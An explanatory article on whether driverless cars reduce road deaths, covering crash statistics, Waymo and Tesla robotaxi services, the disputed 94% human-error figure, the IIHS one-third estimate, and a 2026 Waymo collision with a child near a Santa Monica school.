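# Self-driving cars and road safety: what has been shown, and the problem of sharing roads with human drivers

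## Road deaths, automated driving and where driverless cars operate

In a self-driving car, hardware and software do all the driving, from watching the road to steering and braking. Engineers call this combination an automated driving system (ADS). In late 2026, companies in the United States and China carry passengers in such cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and they present the technology as a way to reduce road deaths. How much it can reduce them depends partly on where people die and where the cars drive.

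### Deaths on the road

Crashes killed about 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Any world total is an estimate, because many countries keep poor records of deaths. The Global Burden of Disease study put the 2023 total at 1.34 million, as The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported. The 21% in the WHO headline is the fall in deaths per head of population between 2011 and 2025. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, as explained in *WHO new data* from iRAP, a charity that rates the safety of roads. Over the same years the world gained more than a billion motor vehicles. Crashes remain the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29.

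Low- and middle-income countries have about 60% of the world's vehicles but 92% of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). DevelopmentAid's *Road safety and traffic accidents*, drawing on WHO's 2023 status report, puts 44% of deaths in lower-middle-income countries, 35% in upper-middle-income countries, 13% in low-income countries and 8% in high-income countries. Low-income countries have that 13% of deaths with under 1% of the world's vehicles. Their death rate is about six times that of high-income countries, at 43.8 per 100,000 people compared with 7.5, according to The Star's report. Worldwide, more than half of those killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and motorcyclists alone make up nearly a third of all road deaths.

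The United States has about 3% of the world's road deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle and road safety, projects 36,640 deaths for 2025, down from 43,230 in 2021. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one death every 91 million miles. The rate was 1.08 in 2014, 1.11 in 2019 and 1.38 in 2021, so the recent improvement has mostly reversed the rise of the pandemic years.

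Newer figures show a further decline. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, released on 10 November 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. Because the rate usually rises in the second half of a year, this figure should be compared with the 1.05 for the first half of 2025 rather than the full-year 1.10. The rate also varies widely by place. In the first quarter of 2026, it was an estimated 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi. Comparisons between automated and human drivers therefore need to specify which human drivers and which roads they cover.

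### Cars that need a watching driver and cars that do not

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The most important difference between levels for safety is whether a human must watch the road.

In a Level 2 car the system steers and controls speed, but the person in the driver's seat remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company sells to private owners, works this way. If the software fails to register a stopped truck, the human has to brake, and the design counts on that human paying attention. A Level 4 car needs no such person. The system drives, and when it meets trouble it has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. (Level 3 sits awkwardly in between, with a human who may look away but must take over on request; Level 5 would mean a car that can drive anywhere a person can, and nobody offers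 one.)

A Level 4 car has that independence only within its operating conditions: the roads, areas, speeds and weather for which its makers designed it. The industry calls this the operational design domain. For a taxi service, the most visible limit is the boundary of the service area. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs the largest American fleet. Its *Where you can go* gives an area of 315 square miles for metropolitan Phoenix, while its cars in Las Vegas keep to 24 square miles. The car will not make a trip that begins inside the boundary and ends outside it. Companies usually widen their operating conditions as they gain experience, but the conditions can also narrow, as the freeway restriction of November 2026 showed.

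A car designed for Level 4 may still have a person at the wheel while its makers test it. Driverless operation means driving with no human driver in the car, with or without passengers. In supervised operation, the system drives while someone in the car stands ready to intervene. On test vehicles that person is usually an employee, called the safety operator. A company can run both kinds of operation at once. In July 2026, according to a post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Waymo was about to remove its specialists from behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa while starting to run a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present. Supervised miles are different evidence from driverless miles because they test the software and an alert human together, and the human may have prevented crashes that the software would have had.

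Companies that run driverless cars employ remote assistance staff, who help when the software cannot resolve a situation. For example, if cones close a lane and the only way around crosses a solid line, the car stops and sends its camera views to an operator, who confirms that the lane is closed or suggests a path. The car's own system still steers and brakes, and it must avoid anything that enters that path. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers continuously over a data link.

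A crash involvement rate is the number of crashes a vehicle is part of per million miles, whoever is at fault. If another driver hits a driverless car from behind at a red light, the crash counts toward the driverless car's rate. Counting crashes this way avoids arguments over blame and includes cases where an automated car brakes so oddly that people keep running into it, though it may seem unfair when the car was stationary. Waymo's published comparison, in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, uses this kind of rate.

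Most of the American data come from the federal crash-reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01, under which NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automation. Waymo says the operator of an automated driving system must report any physical contact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. This threshold is low, and 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers have no comparable reporting requirement, and NHTSA estimates that about a third of their injury crashes are not recorded in police reports. Comparing a raw count of reports under the order with a count of police reports therefore makes automated cars look worse than they are.

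### From sensor to brake

Many times a second, an automated driving system detects what is around the car, predicts what moving objects will do, plans a path, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

Self-driving cars use sensors to perceive their surroundings. Cameras capture the colour and detail needed to read traffic lights and signs. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works well in darkness and fog. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of nearby surfaces. Waymo combines all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. Software then picks out objects, estimates the position and speed of each, and classifies it as, for example, a car, cyclist or pedestrian. The software also has to recognise each object as the same one it detected a tenth of a second ago, because it uses the object's past movement to work out where it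 is heading. Many systems also match the sensor picture against a detailed stored map to locate the car to within centimetres.

Prediction turns each track into several possible futures, each with a probability. These depend heavily on the object's class. A car in the next lane will probably stay in its lane, a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and a traffic cone will not move. If the system misclassifies a person, it can therefore predict the wrong movement even when its sensors have detected them.

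The planning software compares possible paths for the next several seconds and scores them on collision risk, compliance with traffic law, progress and comfort. Engineers have to decide how likely a hazard must be before the car brakes hard, which involves a trade-off that more computing power does not remove. With too low a threshold, the car will stop for drifting plastic bags and risk being hit from behind, but with too high a threshold it may brake too late for a person.

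Braking is where the time spent on the earlier steps turns into distance. A car at speed v that starts to brake after a delay t, and then slows at a constant rate a, needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 65 km/h (40 mph) a car covers 18 metres a second. Hard braking on dry asphalt slows it by about 7 metres per second each second, so it travels 23 metres between the start of braking and stopping. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 27 metres before braking and stops in about 50. A system that takes half a second from detection to braking adds only 9 metres and stops in about 32. Braking sooner also makes a crash that the car cannot avoid less likely to kill. According to WHO's fact sheet, a pedestrian hit by the front of a car is 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 km/h as at 50, and a car braking this hard slows from 65 to 50 in 0.6 seconds.

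In some newer systems, a single trained neural network does much of this work without clean divisions between the steps. The system still performs the same functions, but it is harder to tell after a crash which one failed.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. Published counts of its service areas differ, mostly because the number kept changing. Waymo's help page *Service areas* listed 11 in May 2026. On 1 September the company opened public rides in three more and gave the total as 14 in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026). On the same day, Herger (2026) gave the total as 13 in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, one too few. By 21 October Waymo (2026) also had riders in Las Vegas, its 15th service area, and was adding the airport to their service, though it had not yet opened the city to everyone.

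Waymo does not publish its fleet size in each area. Herger's post cites Bloomberg's estimates, and the table lists them beside Waymo's own mileage for the five areas in its safety data.

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 (Waymo) | Estimated vehicles, September 2026 (Herger) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | over 500 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | over 900 |
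| Austin | 21.1 million | over 300 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | over 200 |
| Total | 271.3 million | over 3,100 |

Miami has more than 200 vehicles, Nashville and Dallas have about 100 each, and other cities have smaller numbers. The city counts add up to somewhat more than 3,600, which fits the total of about 4,000 that the news site NeuronFeed gave in the summer. Nearly nine-tenths of the miles come from Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles, which get little snow or ice, so there is less evidence about winter roads.

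In June 2026 the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to another post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Americans drove about 64 billion miles a week in 2025, so Waymo's share is around one mile in 16,000. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), but its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles. Waymo's term for driverless miles, "rider-only", is therefore a little misleading. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, but a crash can't injure anyone inside it.

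Tesla's driverless service is newer and much smaller. On 3 September 2026 it began operating the Cybercab commercially in Austin, with a small number of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a person in the car cannot take over in the usual way. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the car's certification the same day. It estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 Cybercabs, but this is not the number carrying passengers. Tesla had been running a robotaxi service in Austin with its ordinary Model Y since June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. By the summer of 2026 it was expanding the service to other Texas markets and to Miami.

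Zoox, which Amazon owns, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel. Its cabin is symmetrical, and passengers face each other. Zoox opened to riders in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later. In the summer of 2026, it was preparing to start in Austin and Miami.

Outside the United States, the main operators are Chinese. Baidu (through its Apollo Go service), Pony.ai and WeRide all run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and WeRide also runs them in Abu Dhabi. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, which puts Apollo Go on a similar scale to Waymo, though that figure is now a year old. Waymo has no public service abroad yet. It is preparing to operate in Madrid and in Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028.

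## Which crashes an automated driver can prevent

People promoting automated cars have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes, a figure from a careful government survey. But the survey's investigators recorded something narrower than the cause of each crash, so the figure does not show that replacing human drivers could prevent nearly all road deaths.

### Where the 94% comes from

From 2005 to 2007, NHTSA sent investigators to crash scenes around the United States for its National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. Their main sample of 5,470 crashes represents about 2.2 million crashes involving cars or other light vehicles in which at least one vehicle needed towing and somebody called an ambulance. The investigators recorded how the vehicles were moving, what made the collision imminent and which conditions may have contributed, and tried to identify a "critical reason" for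 each crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, which is often the last failure in a chain. The investigators assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. It was unknown in the other 2%.

Suppose a driver glances at a phone on a wide, fast road and hits a pedestrian who is crossing there because the nearest crosswalk is half a mile away. The investigators would record the driver's inattention as the critical reason. A closer crosswalk or a lower speed limit might also have prevented the crash, but the investigators normally assigned only one critical reason per crash, the last failure before it, and that is seldom the road's layout. They gave road design as the critical reason in only about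 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. The survey probably also undercounts vehicle faults, because the investigators mostly inspected only the outside of vehicles.

The NHTSA summary warns readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of a crash, but people citing the finding soon left the warning out. State agencies and the federal Department of Transportation claimed that 94% of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles, according to a January 2022 Associated Press report in Transport Topics, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) also cites the number as a reason to expect that replacing the human driver will improve safety.

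Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, told the Associated Press that the claim was misleading and dangerous because it relieved everyone except the driver of responsibility. NHTSA removed the claim from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Homendy accepted in that interview that road users' decisions explain some crashes, but she rejected the percentage and criticised automated-vehicle companies for using it to suggest that their cars would fix the problem.

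Homendy (2026) has since made the same argument about aviation in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, describing human error in complex systems as a consequence of deeper failures. One of her examples was a railway crossing in Mendon, Missouri, where a train hit a dump truck and derailed in 2022. The NTSB found that the crossing's design made it hard for drivers to see trains and for heavy trucks to stop. Missouri could then deal with that crossing and 49 others, which it would have had no reason to do if the NTSB had simply blamed the truck driver.

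An automated driver might not have prevented a crash that better driving would have. It could misjudge the same gap in traffic, or make a mistake that a person would not. The 94% figure is not an upper limit either, because a slick road was the critical reason for about half of the crashes that the investigators attributed to the environment, and a car that slowed down for ice would avoid some of those. To estimate what automation could prevent, researchers have to review the crashes and work out what a different driver would have done.

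### The estimate of one third

Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby did this with the same survey. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. As IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains, they reviewed the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the drivers' contributions into five categories:

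- Sensing and perceiving: the driver was distracted, could not see properly or recognised a hazard too late.
- Predicting: the driver misjudged a gap, another vehicle's speed or what someone else was about to do.
- Planning and deciding: the driver went too fast or too slowly for the conditions, drove aggressively or followed too closely.
- Execution and performance: the driver took the wrong evasive action or overcorrected.
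- Incapacitation: the driver was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. They assumed that these vehicles would prevent every crash that involved only sensing errors (23% of the total) and every crash with an incapacitated driver (another 10%). Together these make up the one third in the headlines. Some of the remaining crashes were unavoidable, such as those following a burst tyre or a broken axle, but most involved errors that better sensing alone would not remove.

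The 23% is lower than the figure in NHTSA's summary, in which recognition errors were the critical reason in about 39% of all crashes. Much of the gap probably comes from how each group counted. If a driver was speeding and also looked away, NHTSA's investigators could choose inattention as the single critical reason. The IIHS researchers would leave that crash out of their 23%, since a car with perfect sensors might still have been going too fast to stop.

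One third is therefore an estimate of what better sensing and constant sobriety would achieve if automated cars otherwise took the same risks as people. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and many of these errors are choices, such as how fast to drive and how much distance to leave. The 40% can't be added to the 33%, because a drunk driver may also speed. In an automated car, engineers make these choices in advance. In Transport Topics' *Study: Autonomous Vehicles Won't Make Roads Completely Safe*, Cicchino said that the number of crashes prevented would depend heavily on how companies program the cars, including whether the cars obey speed limits. IIHS also wanted the cars to drive more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor. Passengers in a hurry may not like this, and a company with cautious cars could lose customers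 to one with faster cars.

The industry disputed the estimate. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected to the study's assumptions about which crashes the cars could prevent, according to Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds*. Driving Vision News reported that companies expected to prevent crashes with a much wider range of causes. Developers said they were already putting safety ahead of speed and convenience, according to RK Motors' *IIHS Study*.

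This reply is convincing where the law sets a clear rule, because a company can program its cars to keep to the speed limit and check that they do. It is less convincing for prediction, because a company's good intentions do not help its software predict what another driver will do. It is also less convincing for caution beyond what the law requires, because engineers have to decide how much is enough. The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since IIHS had never ruled out preventing more than a third of crashes.

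### Fatal crashes replayed in simulation

Waymo tested its own software against fatal crashes in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), which identified 107 such crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers left out crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, places without a suitable map, and vehicles unlike Waymo's cars, such as motorcycles and heavy trucks. This left 72 crashes, in which the software could take the place of 91 drivers.

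The researchers divided these drivers into initiators, who made the first unexpected move, and responders, who had to react to it. If one car ran a red light and hit another that was crossing on green, the driver who ran the light was the initiator. Waymo's software replaced that driver in one simulation and the driver with the green light in another. When the software was the responder, the researchers timed its approach so that the two cars would collide unless the software acted, and the other car did not try to avoid the crash. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

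| Type of crash | Avoided as initiator | Avoided as responder | Less severe as responder | Unchanged as responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | none simulated | – | – |
| Rear-end | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 | 4 | 3 |

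The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because stopping at red lights, waiting for gaps and staying in lane are what one would expect of a working system that follows traffic law and cannot get drunk. The result shows that the software would not have repeated the mistakes that killed people in Chandler. It is weak evidence about whether the software would make new mistakes, because the sample contains only situations that ended badly with a human driver, and none of the far more numerous ones that people got through safely.

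The responder simulations were a harder test, and the software avoided 82% of those crashes. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, it did not need to brake hard or swerve. In one, for example, it predicted that a speeding car would run a red light, and slowed until the car had passed. In the four crashes that it made less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path too late for it to avoid a collision. In one of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%, while in another the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the car.

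These results fit with the IIHS argument that programming matters. The IIHS estimate applies to cars that take the same risks as human drivers, while Waymo designed its software not to exceed the speed limit. However, the results come from the company's own simulations of a small sample of crashes, all on dry roads, using software from February 2021. The simulations compare the software with the drivers who crashed, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted, not with an attentive driver. Waymo later built a model of an attentive driver, and in January 2026 it used such a model to defend its car after a real crash.

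### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draw on video from the school and the car. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

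The car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and presented the difference as evidence of the car's safety benefit.

The stopping formula, d = vt + v²/(2a), helps explain the difference. A car that slows from speed v to speed u travels (v² − u²)/(2a) while braking. At 17 mph, it covers 7.6 metres a second. With the same hard braking as before, 7 metres per second each second, it needs 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph but only 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. Waymo's hypothetical human driver would therefore have started braking 2.3 metres closer to the girl, or about 0.3 seconds later.

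Critics accept that the car reacted quickly but question its speed before the girl appeared. Waymo's model of an attentive human covers only the response to a sudden conflict. Until then, the modelled human drives exactly as the automated car did, according to the Waymo paper *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*. If Waymo used the model in the same way here, the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thinks this is the wrong comparison. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have taken extra care before seeing the girl, because children often step out from between cars at school drop-off. He also pointed out, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have faster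 reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. It assumes that the girl came into view 7.4 metres ahead, and that the automated car took 0.5 seconds to start braking and the attentive human 0.8 seconds. Waymo's post does not give these figures, but they reproduce its two impact speeds.

| Speed before braking | Automated car | Attentive human |
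|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops 0.8 metres short | hits her at 9 mph |
| 10 mph | stops 3.7 metres short | stops 2.4 metres short |

On these assumptions, a human driving at 10 mph would have done better than the automated car at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly. The automated car would also have stopped in time from 15 mph if she had come into view at the same distance. This is true whatever the exact delay or braking rate, because any car with room to slow from 17 to 6 mph has room to stop from 15 (17² − 6² is 253, and 15² is only 225). Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about nine seconds to every 100 metres, which seems a small delay outside a school at drop-off time. Neither Waymo nor Koopman gives measurements of how fast human drivers pass the school in the morning, so the calculation supports Koopman's view of what a careful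 driver could do, but not a claim that a typical driver would have done better.

Some critics also accused the car of speeding, but it was under the limit when it hit her. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* put the limit at 15 mph, but the NTSB found that the crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of the 15-mph zone. At 17 mph the car would have covered those 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, and the preliminary findings do not include its speed inside the slower zone.

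NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, notes that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at these times, and whether they keep to the speed limit. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its findings in March, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed the case as ongoing in April.

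### Crashes that no single car can avoid

Slowing down near a school lets a car avoid some crashes that it otherwise couldn't, but it cannot prevent them all. Even a car that reacted instantly would travel 23 metres while braking to a stop from 40 mph. If somebody steps out closer than that, braking alone cannot prevent a collision unless the person gets clear in time, and there may be no room to steer around them. A city could lower its speed limits or build barriers and safer crossings, but the car's software cannot.

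Other crashes do not depend on the automated car's speed. One of the three rear-end crashes in the Chandler simulations involved a car standing at a red light. In Los Angeles on 26 July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck a Waymo coming the other way, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The Waymo could not have helped the pedestrian, who was seriously hurt before it was involved. Both of its passengers reported injuries, and quicker evasive action might conceivably have helped them.

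In Miami Beach the same month, a Waymo had stopped for a car pulling out of a parking lane. The other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's mandatory report to NHTSA appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. An automated driver might have prevented this crash if it had been driving the car that made the U-turn.

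## From public demonstrations to driverless service

One successful trip shows that a car can drive itself on one route on one day. A company that sells rides has to complete every trip safely, even when something unusual happens. Researchers were already giving impressive demonstrations in 1995, but the public could not hail a driverless car until 25 years later.

### Demonstrations and forecasts, 1995 to 2020

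In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Their program found the centre of the lane from video of markings, road edges and ruts, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers had to take the wheel because of low sun, shadows and newly paved roads without markings. They worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

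That November, a German team drove more than 1,600 km from Munich to Odense, Denmark, in a car that controlled its speed as well as its steering. The car drove itself for about 95% of the way, according to Lategahn, Schreiber and colleagues. Its longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km, and it reached 180 km/h, though at that speed the safety driver had to look out for distant obstacles. It changed lanes more than 400 times, but only when the safety driver told it to, because it could not see behind itself. These details come from Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*.

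Such percentages are a poor measure of how close a car is to driving without a person. In 2015, a car from the supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a trip between San Francisco and New York. That was hardly more than the 98% of 1995, although the Delphi car handled much more of the driving task. If people had to steer the same share of the 4 million miles Waymo now drives each week as Pomerleau and Jochem did of their trip, they would steer about 70,000 miles a week.

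DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested vehicles with no one on board, on courses it controlled. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert route, and the best covered 7.5 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year. In 2007, DARPA staged a race in a mock city, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars, and six of the 11 teams finished, according to DARPA (2014).

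Google put a car with no driver into ordinary traffic in Austin in October 2015. Its passenger was Steve Mahan, who is legally blind. He had earlier ridden with a test driver and a police escort, and then in a closed parking lot. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes how the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian with a stroller on a sunny morning. NZ Herald's *Google says it has driven more than 2 million miles* reports that Google spent six months examining the car's performance before the ride. After the ride, Google's fleet drove another million miles with test drivers.

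By then companies were promising much more. Baidu's Wang Jin said in 2015 that the company would be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* lists both among the forecasts that failed. According to KVIA's *Self-driving cars* (2019), Elon Musk had talked of a Tesla crossing the country by itself in 2017, and GM had promised driverless rides for 2019 and Ford for 2021. Musk and Ford missed their dates too, and GM postponed its San Francisco service indefinitely, as Business Insider reported. Pomerleau's forecasts were closer. In 1995 his team expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, and in 2015 he thought commercially available self-driving cars were probably another five or ten years away.

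Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public on 8 October 2020, beginning with existing customers (Waymo, 2020). Its cars drove only about 74,000 driverless miles there that year, according to figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). By mid-2026 the fleet was driving that distance about every three hours.

### What a chosen trip leaves out

Engineers staging a demonstration can choose an easy route, rehearse it and wait for good weather. In a driverless service, passengers choose the trips. The company can limit trips to an area it has mapped, but its cars must handle whatever streets, junctions and pick-up points those trips involve. If a storm arrives while a car is carrying passengers, it must either drive in the rain or find somewhere safe to stop.

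A supervisor can make a car look more capable than it is. If a safety operator brakes because the car seems slow to detect a cyclist, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped on its own. Engineers can replay the recording in simulation, but they have to assume what the cyclist would have done. In the 2004 desert race, no operators could correct the vehicles' mistakes, so the failures were obvious. Supervision also adds a risk, because the operator may not react in time. This happened in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

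The hazards of driving change at night. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that the company's cars in San Francisco met 65% fewer pedestrians and 85% fewer cyclists late at night than at other times. They also had fewer collisions and minor contacts per mile between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But some studies of human drivers find more deaths per mile at night, probably because more people are drunk, tired or speeding. An automated car still shares the road with drunk drivers, and a good record in daytime traffic doesn't show how well it copes with them late at night.

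Road works and emergencies change the rules a car normally follows. German road crews paint yellow lines beside the usual white ones, and the car that drove to Odense had black-and-white vision, so its developers concluded that the next version needed colour. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light or close a street that is open on the car's map. California now requires companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted these rules in April and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To comply, companies need staff and communications that a demonstration does not require.

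### Situations that arise once in a million miles

Suppose that some dangerous situation arises once every million miles on average, at random. A fleet that drives m miles can expect to meet it m/1,000,000 times, and the chance that it meets it at least once is

P = 1 − e^(−m/1,000,000).

The table applies this to several real distances. The 9 million miles figure comes from California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) and is the total for all companies with California testing permits in the year to November 2025.

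| Driving | Miles | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh to San Diego, 1995 | 2,850 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| California's minimum for each stage of testing | 50,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Google and Waymo's road tests, 2009 to 2017 | 3.5 million | 3.5 | 97% |
| All California test fleets, one year | 9 million | 9 | over 99.9% |
| A service the size of Waymo's, one week | 4 million | 4 | 98% |

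The service encounters the situation about every 42 hours. Google and Waymo's test fleet would have encountered it three or four times in eight years, which is too few to show that the software handles it reliably. If the software failed one time in ten, the service would have a failure every two and a half weeks, but there would be a 70% chance that the eight years of testing included none.

There are also many kinds of rare situation. If there were a thousand, each arising once every million miles, a company that had driven 50,000 miles would have encountered about 49 of them. A service driving 4 million miles a week would encounter such situations 4,000 times a week. But real hazards are not spread evenly. A company could drive 100 million miles in Phoenix and learn very little about driving on ice. Showing that a self-driving car is less likely than a human driver to kill someone takes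 far more driving than encountering each hazard once.

### Why California stopped counting takeovers

For more than a decade, the main public data on test fleets were California's counts of takeovers, which the industry calls disengagements. From 2014, companies had to report when a safety operator took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The rate of takeovers per mile also depended on where a company tested and how cautious its operators were, so a lower rate did not necessarily mean better software.

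Two companies with identical software could report different numbers of takeovers. One might test on wide suburban streets and tell its operators to wait until they are sure that something is wrong, while the other tests in a crowded city centre and tells its operators to take over at the first doubt. The second company would report more takeovers, although its instructions are safer. If the state judged companies by the count, it would reward them for having operators wait.

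Researchers found these problems in the real reports. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that companies chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies and differed in how they reported. The state had not defined a takeover precisely enough for companies to report consistently, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Comparing one company's reports over time is also difficult. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the reports did not record the type of road, and that a company could change its technology or the point at which the software handed control back.

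The counts also left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. Once a company had a permit for commercial deployment, it did not have to report takeovers in that service, so the figures covered the preparation for driverless service better than the service itself.

California dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation which stops the system from driving reliably, cars that get stuck and, during testing, hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed and slows by more than 5 metres per second each second for at least half a second. The new rules leave less to companies' judgement than the old counts did,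 but companies still decide what counts as a malfunction. The speed-limit threshold also excludes hard braking on slower roads, such as a 25-mph street outside a school.

### Taking the driver out

No single kind of test covers everything, so developers usually use several before they carry the public. In simulation, they can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, varying a car's speed or the moment a child steps out. Waymo (2017) reported that it was simulating more than 10 million miles a day by November 2017, when it began driverless testing near Phoenix. That daily total was nearly three times the distance its cars had driven themselves on public roads in eight years. However, simulated pedestrians behave only as the engineers' model allows, and engineers can't simulate a hazard they haven't thought of.

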